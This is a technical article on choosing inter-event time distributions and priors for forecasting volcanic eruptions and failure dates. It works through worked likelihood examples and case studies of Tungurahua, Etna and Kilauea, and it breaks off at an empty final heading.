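The lognormal distribution describes a time between events that is the product of many independent factors. Its hazard eventually falls toward zero, so after a long enough wait, the chance of an event in the next hour keeps decreasing. This decrease is hard to reconcile with a source that is still loading.

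A forecaster can remove the trend, estimate the coefficient of variation (CV), look at the shortest and longest gaps, and consider which mechanism is plausible, then keep two candidate distributions instead of one.

### Remove the trend first

Suppose events are perfectly regular in rescaled time, with p = 1, k = 20 and 100 hours to go, so the CV of their rescaled gaps is zero. In clock time, the early gaps are nearly five hours long and the late ones last minutes. The CV of these raw gaps is 0.64 when ten hours remain and 1.16 when one hour remains, at which point the usual rule would classify the sequence as clustered.

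If the average gap has shrunk by a factor R and the true CV is c, then for p = 1 and many events

1 + (raw CV)² ≈ (1 + c²) × (ln R / 2) × (R + 1)/(R − 1)

In the Tungurahua record that Ignatieva and colleagues used, the average gap between earthquakes shrank at least twentyfold. A twentyfold fall alone would give otherwise perfectly regular earthquakes a raw CV of about 0.81, not far below the value of 1 expected for random events at a steady rate.

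In other fields, too, a changing rate can be mistaken for memory of past events. *Maximum entropy temporal networks* (2025) notes that a Poisson process with a varying rate can look bursty even though it has no memory. *A model for the distribution of aftershock waiting times* reproduces the spread of gaps between aftershocks with a Poisson process whose rate decays over time.

One remedy is to fit the curve, use it to rescale the event times, and compute the CV of the rescaled intervals. The CV then depends on the fitted curve, and a curve flexible enough to follow chance bursts will make the events look too regular. Estimating the curve and the CV together from the likelihood is safer.

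A useful check needs no curve at all. Neuroscientists, who study irregular trains of nerve impulses, compare each gap only with its neighbour. *Relating Neuronal Firing Patterns to Functional Differentiation of Cerebral Cortex* uses a measure called local variation:

Lv = 3 × the average of [(a − b)/(a + b)]²

where a and b are consecutive gaps. It is 0 for regular events and averages 1 for a Poisson process. A slow trend hardly affects it, because neighbouring gaps have nearly the same expected length. For the regular sequence above, Lv is about 0.002 even when the raw CV is 1.16. For gamma gaps its expected value is 3/(2α + 1), so it also gives a rough estimate of α. *Analysis of temporal properties of wind extremes* (2018) reports that researchers have already applied it to volcanic earthquakes at El Hierro, in the Canary Islands.

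If Lv is well below 1 and the raw CV is above 1, the events are probably regular but occur at a changing rate. If both are above 1, clustering is more plausible.

### How uncertain a CV from ten events is

Ten events give nine gaps. If they come from a gamma distribution with a true CV of 0.5, the estimated CV has a standard error of about 23%, and 95% of estimates should fall roughly between 0.32 and 0.78. That range corresponds to α between about 1.6 and 10, so the hazard after a long silence is uncertain by a factor of six. With 100 gaps, the range for the CV narrows to about 0.44 to 0.57.

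Small samples also bias the estimate. For nine gaps from an exponential distribution, the squared CV averages 0.9 instead of 1, so random events tend to look slightly regular.

Ellsworth and colleagues show how much of the apparent variety between systems could come from estimating the CV from short series. They fitted the Brownian passage time model to 37 series of repeating earthquakes, with magnitudes from −0.7 to 9.2. Most series had between five and ten events, and the estimated CVs ranged from 0.11 to more than 0.9. When they simulated series of the same lengths, all with a true CV of 0.5, the estimates varied about as widely. They proposed 0.5 as a working value for every such series. For a short series, a general value like this may well be better than an estimate from that series alone.

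They also warn against the common shortcut of dividing the gaps in each series by their average and pooling the results. This distorts the distribution because the average is calculated from the same few gaps. With only two gaps, for example, neither can be longer than twice the average, whatever the true distribution.

The estimate should also include the time since the last event. For the Brigham City segment of the Wasatch fault in Utah, an earlier estimate of the mean gap between large earthquakes was 1,282 years. Ellsworth and colleagues included the current gap, which is unusually long, and got 1,476 years. The estimated CV also rose, because leaving out a long unfinished gap makes the sequence look more regular.

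### What the shortest and longest gaps can reveal

The regular distributions are so similar in the middle that they differ mainly at the extremes. Among 1,000 gaps with a CV of 0.5, about 41 would be shorter than a quarter of the average under the Weibull, 19 under the gamma and 2 under the inverse Gaussian. Ellsworth and colleagues found no gap that short among the 147 in 27 earthquake series with accurate dates, where about three would be expected under the gamma and six under the Weibull. This slightly favours the inverse Gaussian, but the comparison is rough because the series don't all have a CV of 0.5.

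Unfortunately, catalogues are least reliable for the shortest and longest gaps. If two earthquakes overlap and an analyst counts them as one, a short gap disappears. If an analyst misses an earthquake, two ordinary gaps become one long gap. Both errors make gamma data look more like inverse Gaussian data. Removing 5% of events at random from a gamma sequence with a CV of 0.5 raises the share of gaps longer than three times the average from 0.23% to about 0.5%, slightly more than under the inverse Gaussian. Ignatieva and colleagues thought their Tungurahua catalogue might be missing about 5% of events.

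A false short gap has the opposite effect. The best-fitting CV of the inverse Gaussian comes from the average of the inverse gaps:

c² = (average of x) × (average of 1/x) − 1

If nine gaps have length 1 and a tenth has length 0.1, their ordinary CV is 0.31, but the inverse Gaussian fit gives 0.85. One earthquake listed twice could create such a short gap. More generally, the estimated CV depends partly on the model. The Tungurahua record gives 0.67 under the gamma model of Ignatieva and colleagues and 0.82 under their inverse Gaussian model.

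When the true distribution is a gamma with a CV of 0.5, each gap between events raises the log-likelihood of the gamma over the best inverse Gaussian by about 0.037 on average, so it takes about 60 gaps to make the data ten times as probable under the gamma. If the inverse Gaussian is the true one, it takes about 110 gaps to favour it by the same factor. Reaching that factor against the exponential takes only six or seven gaps. These are averages for a perfect catalogue with the trend already removed.

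Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) write that for most repeating earthquakes, the exponential is the only candidate distribution that can be ruled out from the data. Parsons (2008) similarly writes that on the southern Hayward fault in California, even a fairly long series of prehistoric earthquakes, on average 151 years apart, hardly narrows down the distribution.

A forecaster with fewer than about a hundred events should keep two candidate distributions. For regular events, the gamma and the inverse Gaussian are the natural pair because they differ most clearly in what they imply about a long gap between events. If the coefficient of variation could plausibly be 1, the exponential should replace one of them.

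### What has fitted volcanoes

The type of earthquake is a useful guide to which distribution to try first. Volcano-tectonic earthquakes, in which rock breaks or slips along faults, are usually random or clustered in time. Long-period earthquakes, which have a lower frequency and often involve moving fluid, are more often regular, as at Tungurahua. One plausible reason is that many of them come from the same small source, which has to recharge between events. Events from many independent sources would look random when combined, even if each source were regular.

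Eruptions have longer records, but these cover whole eruptive histories rather than accelerations towards a single event. In *Temporal models for the occurrence of Etna eruptions*, Sandri, Garcia and colleagues (2025) fitted six distributions to 45 gaps between flank eruptions of Etna since the 1760s. They ranked the distributions by the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2P − 2 ln L, which differs from BIC only in its penalty for extra parameters. The table omits the log-logistic, which came last with an AIC of 248.9. The last two columns follow from the fitted parameters.

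| Distribution | AIC | Implied CV | Eruptions per year after a very long silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Gaussian | 242.4 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Lognormal | 244.6 | 1.09 | Falls to 0 |
| Gamma | 245.6 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Weibull | 246.2 | 0.78 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | 248.5 | 1 | 0.18 |

The inverse Gaussian fit best, but only by a small margin. At the best fit, the data are about five times as probable under it as under the gamma. For a volcano that has been quiet for a long time, however, the gamma hazard is more than three times the inverse Gaussian hazard. With the values Sandri and colleagues fitted, the inverse Gaussian hazard rises after an eruption and then falls to about half the long-run average, although they describe it as rising to a plateau. The gamma hazard rises to about one and a half times the average.

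The published list also gives only the year of each flank eruption, so the gaps can be calculated only in whole years. This imprecision matters most for the shortest gaps, which best distinguish the candidate distributions.

The starting date matters even more. The CV is 1.7 for eruptions since 1600, which suggests clustering, but 0.79 for those since 1760, which suggests some regularity. Most of the difference comes from one very long gap after the 1669 eruption. In the open review of *Temporal models for the occurrence of Etna eruptions*, an anonymous referee objected that the cutoff seemed chosen to give a coherent distribution. Sandri and colleagues replied in May 2026 that a search for changes in the eruption rate had since put the break just before the 1763 eruption. They suspect that records from after 1669 are incomplete, but accept that the long gap may be real. They also reported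 that the inverse Gaussian still ranks first by AIC corrected for small samples.

The earlier paper *A statistical analysis of eruptive activity on Mount Etna, Sicily* instead found that flank eruptions from 1610 to 2008 fit a Poisson process whose rate has risen almost linearly since the mid-1900s. With a few dozen eruptions, it is hard to tell whether activity departs from a constant-rate Poisson process because of this trend or because of the distribution of gaps, as the later study concluded.

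Dzierma and Wehrmann found that for the Chilean volcanoes Villarrica and Llaima, the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic distributions all fit the gaps between eruptions well enough. The Weibull gave the highest probability of a future eruption because its hazard was rising.

### When events trigger other events

A gamma renewal model has a CV above 1 if α is below 1, and its hazard then falls with the time since the last event. Even if this model fits the data well, a renewal model may not be appropriate. If events trigger others, the chance of the next one depends on the whole recent history, not just the time since the last event, and often on how large the earlier events were.

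Etna's summit explosions clearly depart from a renewal process. Sandri and colleagues list 259 between 1986 and 2022, and the gaps between them have a CV of 4.2. The rank correlation between successive gaps is 0.58, so short gaps tend to follow short gaps. In a renewal process the correlation would be zero. Sandri and colleagues therefore divided the explosions into 12 clusters and fitted one distribution to the gaps between the starts of clusters and another to the gaps within them. The inverse Gaussian had the lowest AIC in both cases, but between clusters it beat the lognormal by only 0.3. The gamma shape for those 11 gaps is 4, with a standard error of about 1.7, so ten or so events are again too few to establish much about the distribution.

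A second test compares the variability of the gaps with that of the counts. *Dynamics and orientation selectivity in a cortical model of rodent V1* gives the rule, again from work on nerve impulses. In a renewal process, the variance of the number of events in a long window, divided by the mean number, equals the squared CV of the gaps. If successive gaps are positively correlated, the ratio is higher than that. A trend also produces correlated gaps, so both tests need data in rescaled time.

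Ordinary earthquake catalogues usually fail such tests because of aftershocks. Seismologists often fit a gamma distribution to the gaps between earthquakes in a region, but Naylor, Touati and colleagues (2010) argue in *Earthquake interevent time distributions reflect the proportion of dependent and independent events* that this fit has no physical basis. The gaps are a mixture of short ones within aftershock sequences and longer ones between independent earthquakes. The gamma shape appears where the two overlap and changes with their proportions. In a large region, many aftershock sequences overlap, so the catalogue looks random even though triggering is common. Naylor and colleagues found that the same mixture explains the gaps at Kilauea.

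*Multiple-Time Scaling and Universal Behavior of the Earthquake Interevent Time Distribution* (Bottiglieri, 2010) likewise finds that the distribution's shape depends on several time scales, including the length of the catalogue. *"Universal" Distribution of Inter-Earthquake Times Explained* (Saichev and Sornette, 2006) obtains good fits from a model in which any earthquake can trigger others, and concludes that the supposedly universal distribution is only approximate. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a gamma shape from one catalogue holds for another.

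Kundu, Opris and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-event time statistics of earthquakes as a gauge of volcano activity*, suggest that the distribution of gaps between earthquakes could serve as a warning. At seven volcanoes, they found that the density of gaps of length τ falls as a power of τ over a wide range. The exponent was 0.6 to 0.7 during steady activity, about 1.0 in the years before a major burst of earthquakes at Miyakejima and Sakurajima, in Japan, and about 1.3 during bursts. For a gamma distribution this exponent is 1 − α, so 0.65 means an α of 0.35 and a CV of about 1.7. If the exponent is 1 or more, a gamma distribution needs a cutoff at short gaps.

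The evidence for a warning sign is weak. Only three of the volcanoes had a separate period before a single major burst, and one of them, Kilauea, had an exponent of 0.67, no different from that of steady activity. The exponents were also calculated from gaps in ordinary time, so they depend on how the event rate changes. A power-law acceleration with p = 1 has equal numbers of events in each halving of the remaining time. This spreads the gaps evenly on a logarithmic scale and gives an exponent of 1 whatever the distribution of rescaled gaps. Kundu and colleagues considered the activity before the bursts roughly steady, so an acceleration may not explain their result. But the exponent alone is not enough to distinguish a change in the rate from a change in how events affect one another.

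When triggering is strong, the usual replacement for a renewal model is a self-exciting one, in which every past event adds to the current rate:

λ(t) = μ(t) + the sum over past events of N_i g(t − t_i)

Here μ(t) is the rate of independent events, N_i is the expected number of events that event i triggers directly, and g describes how those triggered events are distributed over time. For earthquakes, N_i increases with magnitude. In a failure forecast, the power-law acceleration would go into μ(t), so that a burst of aftershocks doesn't count as progress towards failure.

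If each event directly triggers half an event on average, half of all events are aftershocks in the long run, and counts over long windows have twice the standard deviation of Poisson counts with the same mean. A renewal model with a CV of 2 gives the same scatter, but it would give the wrong chance of another event in the next hour, because it gives the same chance after a large earthquake as after a small one.

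## How the distribution changes the forecast date

Replacing a Poisson model with a gamma model often moves the most likely failure date very little, but it can halve or double the range of dates around it. To illustrate both effects, suppose events occur on days 0, 20, 31, 46, 54, 65, 70, 74 and 81. Their rate follows a power law with known parameters p = 1 and k = 5, so on day 81, just after the latest event, the forecaster only has to estimate t_f.

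### Building the likelihood

The likelihood of a trial failure date has one term for each gap between events and a final term for the time since the last event. For example, if the trial date is day 100, one term is for the gap from day 74 to day 81.

1. Rescale the gap. With p = 1 the rescaled gap is x = k ln[(t_f − t_(i−1))/(t_f − t_i)], which here is 5 ln(26/19), or 1.57. The curve implies 1.57 expected events in those seven days.
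2. Find the density of the chosen distribution at x. The exponential gives e^(−1.57) = 0.21. A gamma with α = 4 gives (256/6) x³ e^(−4x) = 0.31.
3. Multiply by the rate at the event, λ(81) = 5/19 = 0.26 per day. The density in step 2 is a probability per unit of rescaled time, and the rate converts it to a probability per day.
4. Do the same for the other seven gaps and multiply the eight results together.
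5. Multiply by the probability that a gap lasts at least as long as the rescaled time since the last event. On day 81 no time has passed, so this factor is 1. It falls if the following days are quiet.

Step 3 is easy to leave out because the rate isn't part of the gap distribution. Without this step, the Poisson likelihood would be e^(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of events by day 81. A later failure date lowers Λ, so the likelihood would always be highest at the latest date allowed.

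The example starts at an event so that every gap is complete. A real record often starts at an arbitrary moment, so the gap before its first event began at some unknown earlier time. *The Effect of Interspike Interval Statistics on the Information Gain* (Koyama and Kostal, 2014) therefore gives the first event a separate density. If the process was already running and its mean rescaled gap is 1, that density at x is the probability that a gap lasts longer than x. The correction changes nothing for a Poisson process, because the time since the last event doesn't affect the wait for the next one.

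Berman (1981) defined the gamma version of this model in *Inhomogeneous and Modulated Gamma Processes* and applied his methods to coal-mining disasters and to arrivals at an intensive care unit. As Lindqvist recounts, Berman started from every κth event of a Poisson process with a changing rate, then let κ be any positive number. Barbieri and colleagues (2001) developed gamma and inverse Gaussian versions for nerve impulses. Bell and colleagues extended the use of the gamma version to volcanoes in their study of Tungurahua.

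### Eight gaps under two models

The table shows the eight rescaled gaps for three trial dates.

| Event on day | Gap in days | x if t_f = 85 | x if t_f = 100 | x if t_f = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 31 | 11 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 46 | 15 | 1.63 | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| 54 | 8 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 65 | 11 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 70 | 5 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 74 | 4 | 1.55 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
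| 81 | 7 | 5.06 | 1.57 | 0.56 |

If failure were due on day 85, events should have been very frequent by just before day 80, and the last gap would be five times the average. A gap that long occurs about 0.6% of the time under an exponential distribution and about three times in a million under a gamma distribution with α = 4.

If failure were due on day 140, all eight gaps would instead be shorter than average, taking up only 4.3 units of rescaled time in total. Random events come that fast about 7% of the time, but events with α = 4 do so only about 0.1% of the time.

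Multiplying everything out gives these likelihoods, relative to day 100:

| Failure date | Poisson | Gamma, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 85 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| Day 90 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Day 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 110 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Day 120 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Day 140 | 0.18 | 0.003 |

The choice of model has little effect on the best single date, which is about day 99 under the Poisson model and day 101 under the gamma model, but it greatly changes the range. The dates at least a tenth as likely as day 100 run from day 85 to about day 151 under the Poisson model, and only from about day 91 to day 121 under the gamma model. Both ranges extend further on the late side because the current rate differs little between a failure 40 days away and one 60 days away.

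The narrower range depends on α being 4. With t_f = 100, the eight rescaled gaps have a CV of about 0.3, so they look more regular than α = 4 implies (a CV of 0.5). But eight gaps are too few to estimate the CV precisely, and if the events were random and fell evenly by chance, the gamma range would be too narrow.

### Keeping the mean gap at 1

Both distributions in the example have a mean of 1, so k = 5 means the same in each model.

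Published models don't always follow this convention. Ignatieva and colleagues scale the gamma distribution to a mean of 1, but not the Weibull or inverse Gaussian. Their Weibull model has a mean rescaled gap of Γ(1 + 1/w)/w, which is about 0.61 at their fitted shape of 1.487. In their inverse Gaussian model, a single parameter, fitted at 0.665, is both the mean and the square of the CV. The actual event rate is therefore about λ(t)/0.61 in the Weibull model and λ(t)/0.67 in the inverse Gaussian model.

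This explains why their estimate of k, with time in days, is 295 for the gamma model but only 171 for the Weibull, although both describe the same earthquakes. Dividing 171 by the mean gap gives 282, within 5% of the gamma value. The inverse Gaussian k of 232 becomes about 348, but that model also has a noticeably lower exponent p, so its curve has a different shape.

If k is free, it adjusts to the difference between distributions and the failure date hardly changes. The date can be wrong when a forecaster fixes k at a value taken from another model or an earlier eruption. In the eight-gap example, switching to a distribution with a mean of 0.67 would move the forecast towards a date at which the gaps average 0.67 instead of 1. With k still at 5, that date is about day 124, more than three weeks later than before.

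### Information per event

How much a distribution narrows the range of dates depends on how strongly each gap counts against a wrong rate. Suppose the true rate is e^θ times the assumed one, so that θ is the error in the logarithm of the rate. The density of a rescaled gap is then e^θ f(e^θ x). At θ = 0, the slope of its logarithm with respect to θ is

s(x) = 1 + x f′(x)/f(x)

If the assumed rate is right, the slope of a gap's log-likelihood with respect to the log-rate averages zero over many gaps. The variance of this slope is the Fisher information, I. If the rate is constant and n is large, the standard error of the estimated log-rate after n gaps is about 1/√(nI). For a Poisson process, I = 1, so 25 gaps give the rate with a standard error of about 20%.

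For the gamma distribution, the slope is α(1 − x). The variance of x is 1/α, so the information is α² × 1/α = α. For the Weibull, (gx)^w follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so the information is w². Koyama and Kostal calculate the information for the inverse Gaussian and the lognormal. The last three columns compare the distributions at the same CV.

| Distribution | Slope s(x) | Information per event | CV = 0.5 | CV = 1 | CV = 2 |
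|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − x | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Gamma | α(1 − x) | α = 1/CV² | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weibull | w[1 − (gx)^w] | w² | 4.4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Inverse Gaussian | (1/x − x)/(2c²) − 1/2 | 1/CV² + 1/2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Lognormal | −(ln x + σ²/2)/σ² | 1/ln(1 + CV²) | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.62 |

For regular events, the choice among the last four distributions barely matters, since each event provides as much information as 4 to 4.5 random ones. For clustered events, each event provides three times as much information under the inverse Gaussian as under the gamma. Koyama and Kostal also prove that the gamma has the least information of any distribution with the same CV, so it is the cautious choice for a forecaster who trusts an estimate of the CV but not the exact shape.

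The extra 1/2 for the inverse Gaussian assumes that the CV is known. If the CV also has to be estimated from the same gaps, the extra information still helps track changes in the rate, but it doesn't help estimate the rate's average level.

### From the rate to the failure date

For a power-law acceleration with k and p known, the standard error of t_f is about

r √[(1 + p)/(p² λ r I)]

where r is the time remaining and λ is the current rate. For p = 1 the product λr equals k, and the formula becomes r√(2/(kI)). With k = 20, a gamma process with α = 4 cuts the Poisson figure of 32% of the remaining time to 16%. In general a gamma interval narrows as 1/√α, so events have to become four times as regular, measured by α, to halve it.

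The standard error also depends on the exponent p. At the same current rate and remaining time, it is 1.7 times as large for p = 0.5 as for p = 1, because the rate rises less steeply as the date approaches.

These formulas assume that the rate changes little within one gap. Koyama and Kostal checked a similar approximation by simulating gamma events with α = 2 and a rate that rose and fell in a regular cycle. The approximation worked well even when the rate varied strongly and each cycle contained only three events on average. With k = 5 the rate rises by about a fifth in a typical gap, so the formulas give only rough results for the eight-gap example.

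Most of the information about t_f comes from the recent part of the sequence. When p = 1, three-quarters of it comes from the period since the remaining time was twice its current value. In the example, with failure on day 100, that period started on day 62 and contains only the last four events. Early events mainly help estimate k and p when those are unknown.

A single α for the whole record can therefore mislead if the events become more regular, as they did at Tungurahua. It averages in the early gaps, which contribute little to the forecast date, so it understates how much information the late gaps carry. A model whose CV can change with the rate would avoid this. *On the spike train variability characterized by variance-to-mean power relationship* (2014) builds one for nerve impulses.

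### Fewer events to detect an acceleration

Regular events also make it easier to tell whether the rate is rising at all. In the random-date model of Li and colleagues, where each event raises the log-rate by ℓ, the evidence for acceleration grows as ℓ²n³. If the waits follow a gamma distribution instead of an exponential one, each gap supplies α times as much evidence, and the number of events needed becomes roughly

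n ≈ (12z²/α)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

The number of events required falls only as α^(−1/3). For ℓ = 0.1 and a 5% error rate, it drops from about 15 to about 9 when α = 4. For clustered events with a CV of 2, it rises to about 24. The saving is modest because evidence grows so quickly with each new event that getting four times as much from each gap reduces the number needed by only a few.

*Coding efficiency and detectability of rate fluctuations with non-Poisson neuronal firing* (Koyama) studied the same problem for rates that rise and fall. Koyama simulated sequences of 1,000 events and applied a Bayesian method that could return either a constant rate or a varying one. When the fluctuations were smaller than a threshold, the method returned a constant rate even though the true rate varied. The threshold was lower for more regular events. For small fluctuations in a gamma process, Koyama's formula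 makes it proportional to the CV. At the same CV, the threshold was lowest for inverse Gaussian intervals, higher for lognormal and highest for gamma.

When events are clustered, a test that fails to detect acceleration is weaker evidence against it. The rate may be rising as fast as in a regular sequence, but chance variation makes the rise take longer to detect.

### What happens when the distribution is wrong

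The Poisson and gamma dates in the example were close for a mathematical reason. If the rate barely changes within a gap of length d, then x is approximately λ(t_i)d. Substituting this into the gamma density and multiplying by the rate gives, for each event,

log-likelihood ≈ α[ln λ(t_i) − x] + terms that don't depend on t_f

The expression in brackets is the Poisson log-likelihood, so the gamma log-likelihood is about α times the Poisson one, plus a constant. It peaks at the same date but falls away α times as steeply. Koyama uses this approximation to derive the information in a gamma process.

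In the example, the approximation makes each gamma likelihood the fourth power of the Poisson likelihood. This gives 0.14 at day 90 and 0.34 at day 110, whereas the exact values are 0.05 and 0.57. The approximation gets the narrowing about right but misses the small shift towards later dates.

A Poisson model fitted to regular events thus gives roughly the right date with too wide an interval, and one fitted to clustered events gives too narrow an interval. With many events, the true standard error is the model's standard error multiplied by the CV. If the true CV is 0.5, a nominal 95% interval contains the true date more than 99.9% of the time, so the forecast is less precise than it could be but not overconfident. If the true CV is 2, the interval contains the date only about 67% of the time, so a warning centre using it would miss the date about one time in three while expecting to miss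 it one time in twenty.

Multiplying the Poisson standard error by the CV of the rescaled gaps keeps the simpler calculation and corrects most of the error, whether the Poisson interval is too wide or too narrow. If short gaps tend to follow short gaps, as they do when events trigger one another, the corrected interval will still be too narrow.

The forecast date itself is less reliable when the gaps are far from gamma-distributed. Koyama (2012), in *On the Relation between Encoding and Decoding of Neuronal Spikes*, examines how much information about a constant rate remains when you only count events, as a Poisson model does. With gamma gaps, counting loses no information, because the average gap contains all the information in the data about the rate. With lognormal gaps, the remaining share is σ²/(e^(σ²) − 1), which is 89% when the CV is 0.5, 69% when it is 1 and 40% when it is 2. At a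 CV of 2, a Poisson fit to 100 events is therefore about as precise as the best possible fit to 40.

This loss makes the estimate noisier without pushing it consistently in one direction. A consistent error is also possible, as in Lindqvist's medical example of recurring waves of contractions in the gut. The waves come much more regularly than events in a Poisson process. He modelled the expected number of waves by time t as proportional to t^b, where b = 1 means a constant rate. The estimate of b was 1.14, a slight upward trend, with Weibull gaps and 1.45 with a Poisson model.

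A likely cause is the start of each record. If a record starts at an event and events are regular, the next event cannot come soon. A Poisson model can only represent that pause as a low initial rate, which makes the later rise in the rate look steeper. The effect adds up over many short records but is negligible in one record with hundreds of events. A forecaster with ten events should therefore fit both models before relying on the Poisson date.

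### Tungurahua and the simulations

The Tungurahua earthquakes show how much the choice of distribution matters in one real sequence. Ignatieva and colleagues fitted four models to the record up to 200 minutes before the explosion, treating t_f as unknown. The table gives the dates and intervals converted to hours.

| Model | Mean estimate of t_f, hours after the explosion | Width of 95% interval, hours | Mean estimate of p |
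|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2.0 | 7.9 | 1.29 |
| Gamma | 1.9 | 6.4 | 1.29 |
| Weibull | 2.2 | 6.3 | 1.40 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 1.4 | 7.9 | 0.97 |

The Poisson and gamma means differ by only seven minutes. Ignatieva and colleagues attribute this to the lack of correlation between α and the three parameters of the curve, which means that fixing α at 1 barely moves the curve. The formula for the gamma slope also implies this, because changing α multiplies the slope, but the slope still averages zero at the same value of the rate.

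The gamma interval is about 19% narrower than the Poisson one. The 1/√α rule predicts a 33% reduction for the estimated α of 2.26. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that both fits used the same prior for p, which adds information that doesn't depend on α.

The inverse Gaussian interval is as wide as the Poisson one, although the model's fitted CV of 0.82 implies about twice as much information per event. The model's lower exponent is probably much of the reason the interval is not narrower. The choice of distribution affected the fitted curve as well as the scatter around it, so information per event is not enough to predict the width of an interval when p is free.

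A sequence with an α of 2.26 is only moderately regular. Ignatieva and colleagues examined the effect of stronger regularity by simulating gamma sequences whose true failure time was that of the Tungurahua explosion. They refitted the gamma model to growing portions of five sequences, with α ranging from 1 to 20, and the 95% intervals for t_f narrowed as α increased.

They then simulated sequences with α = 2, 10, 20 and 100 and fitted both the gamma and the Poisson models to each. The gamma intervals narrowed as α increased, while the Poisson intervals stayed about the same width. By the 1/√α rule, the gamma interval at α = 100 should be about a seventh as wide as at α = 2, and the Poisson interval should be ten times as wide as it needs to be. Bell and colleagues found the same narrowing in their simulations, and expect regular "drumbeat" earthquakes to give more precise forecasts than random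 or clustered ones.

These simulations are good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. They can't show how often the intervals contain the true date, because they include only one sequence for each value of α. The simulated events also followed the power law exactly and came from the gamma distribution that the model assumed.

On a real volcano, regular events reduce only the error from scatter, not the error from missing earthquakes or a curve that departs from the power law. The gamma estimate at Tungurahua was 1.9 hours late with a standard deviation of 1.7 hours, so the explosion fell well within its interval. If α had been 100, the same rule would have given a standard deviation of about 15 minutes. If the delay came from missed earthquakes or the wrong curve, the estimate would still have been nearly two hours late, an error of more than seven of these smaller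 standard deviations.

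## Setting priors and updating when events are few

The eight-gap example assumed that the forecaster already knew k and p. In a real sequence, the forecaster has to estimate both from the same few events used to estimate t_f. With eight or ten events, many combinations of k, p and t_f fit about equally well, so the forecast depends heavily on the prior.

### Why k, p and t_f are hard to separate

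With a short record, we can mainly estimate the current event rate and how fast it is rising. If r is the time remaining, a power law gives a current rate of k/r^p, which grows by a fraction p/r per unit of time. Suppose the rate is now 0.25 events per day and rising by 5% a day. Each row of this table matches both values.

| p | Days left | k | Expected events in the last 20 days | Expected events in the last 80 days |
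|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.79 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The three curves differ only in the older part of the record, and Poisson counts of around eight typically vary by about three either way. A forecaster with eight events therefore can't tell a failure 10 days away from one 40 days away unless other information narrows down p.

More events improve the estimates, but slowly. Ignatieva and colleagues had hundreds of earthquakes from Tungurahua and still found k, p and t_f strongly correlated. Bell and colleagues found that their estimate of p became less certain when they stopped fixing the eruption time, because a higher p can offset a later eruption time.

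### How a flat prior can set the answer

A flat prior on k and t_f together is far from neutral, even in the simplest case, although it gives every pair of values the same probability density.

Take the Poisson model with p = 1, a record that starts with an event at time 0, and n further events up to the present time τ. The likelihood is

k^n e^(−kL) / [(t_f − t₁)(t_f − t₂)…(t_f − t_n)], where L = ln[t_f/(t_f − τ)]

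With a flat prior on k, integrating over all its positive values gives

n! / [L^(n+1) (t_f − t₁)(t_f − t₂)…(t_f − t_n)]

This depends only on t_f. When t_f is far in the future, L is close to τ/t_f, so 1/L^(n+1) grows as t_f^(n+1). The product of the other terms grows as t_f^n, so dividing 1/L^(n+1) by that product gives a result proportional to t_f.

Failure in 2,000 days therefore gets twice the weight of failure in 1,000 days, whatever the events were. If the prior on t_f is also flat, the total weight is infinite unless the forecaster sets a latest possible date, and that date then largely determines the forecast. A gamma model has the same problem. For other values of p, the weight grows as t_f^p.

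This happens because a later failure needs a larger k to produce the same events. In the eight-gap example, the best k is about 5 if failure comes on day 100 and about 95 if it comes on day 1,000. The range of k values that fit widens in the same proportion, so a flat prior gives later failure dates more weight. When failure is that far off, the curve is almost level over the record, so this tail in effect represents a constant rate.

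A prior proportional to 1/k removes the reward because it gives equal weight to each doubling of k. The integral becomes (n − 1)!/L^n, and the weight of distant dates levels off at a constant. In the example, this constant is 22% of the weight at day 100 under the Poisson model and 3% under the gamma model with α = 4. The gamma figure is lower because more regular events make the acceleration clearer. Since neither figure is zero, the total weight is still infinite under a flat prior on t_f.

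The prior on t_f therefore also has to fall with time. The next table gives the median failure date, as estimated on day 81, under the Poisson model with k unknown, p = 1 and three choices of the latest date allowed.

| Prior on k | Prior on t_f | Latest date day 200 | Day 500 | Day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Day 148 | Day 341 | Day 687 |
| 1/k | Flat | Day 125 | Day 223 | Day 418 |
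| 1/k | 1/t_f | Day 114 | Day 143 | Day 169 |
| 1/k | 1/t_f² | Day 106 | Day 113 | Day 115 |

In the first row, the events have almost no influence on the answer. In the last row, removing the bound moves the median only to day 117. The 1/t_f² prior used in that row has some justification. For p = 1, the rate at the start of the record grows by a fraction 1/t_f per day, and a flat prior on this growth rate is equivalent to a prior of 1/t_f² on the date.

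A prior is therefore flat only with respect to a particular quantity. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online accelerating precursor identification and dynamic probabilistic prediction for rock slope failures*, fit a straight line to the inverse velocity of a slope, with flat, unbounded priors on t_f and on the line's steepness. The steepness is 1/k, so their prior is equivalent to 1/k² on k. The posterior then has a tail proportional to 1/t_f, which has infinite area. For a slope that is clearly accelerating, the tail may be so low that 50,000 samples never reach it, but early in a sequence the tail could cause trouble.

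In *Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate*, Chastin and Main (2003) averaged the daily earthquake counts before 35 eruptions of Kilauea, aligned so that every eruption fell on day 100. They gave the eruption date a flat prior from day 100 to day 300, choosing the upper limit "to avoid problems with the tail" and because it was close to the usual time between eruptions. The 95% intervals ended on day 105 for a straight line through the inverse rates, day 147 for a power law and day 184 for an exponential. The choice of limit probably has little effect on the straight-line interval, but the exponential interval covers nearly half the allowed range, so that calculation would be worth repeating with the limit at day 200 and day 500.

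### What to use instead

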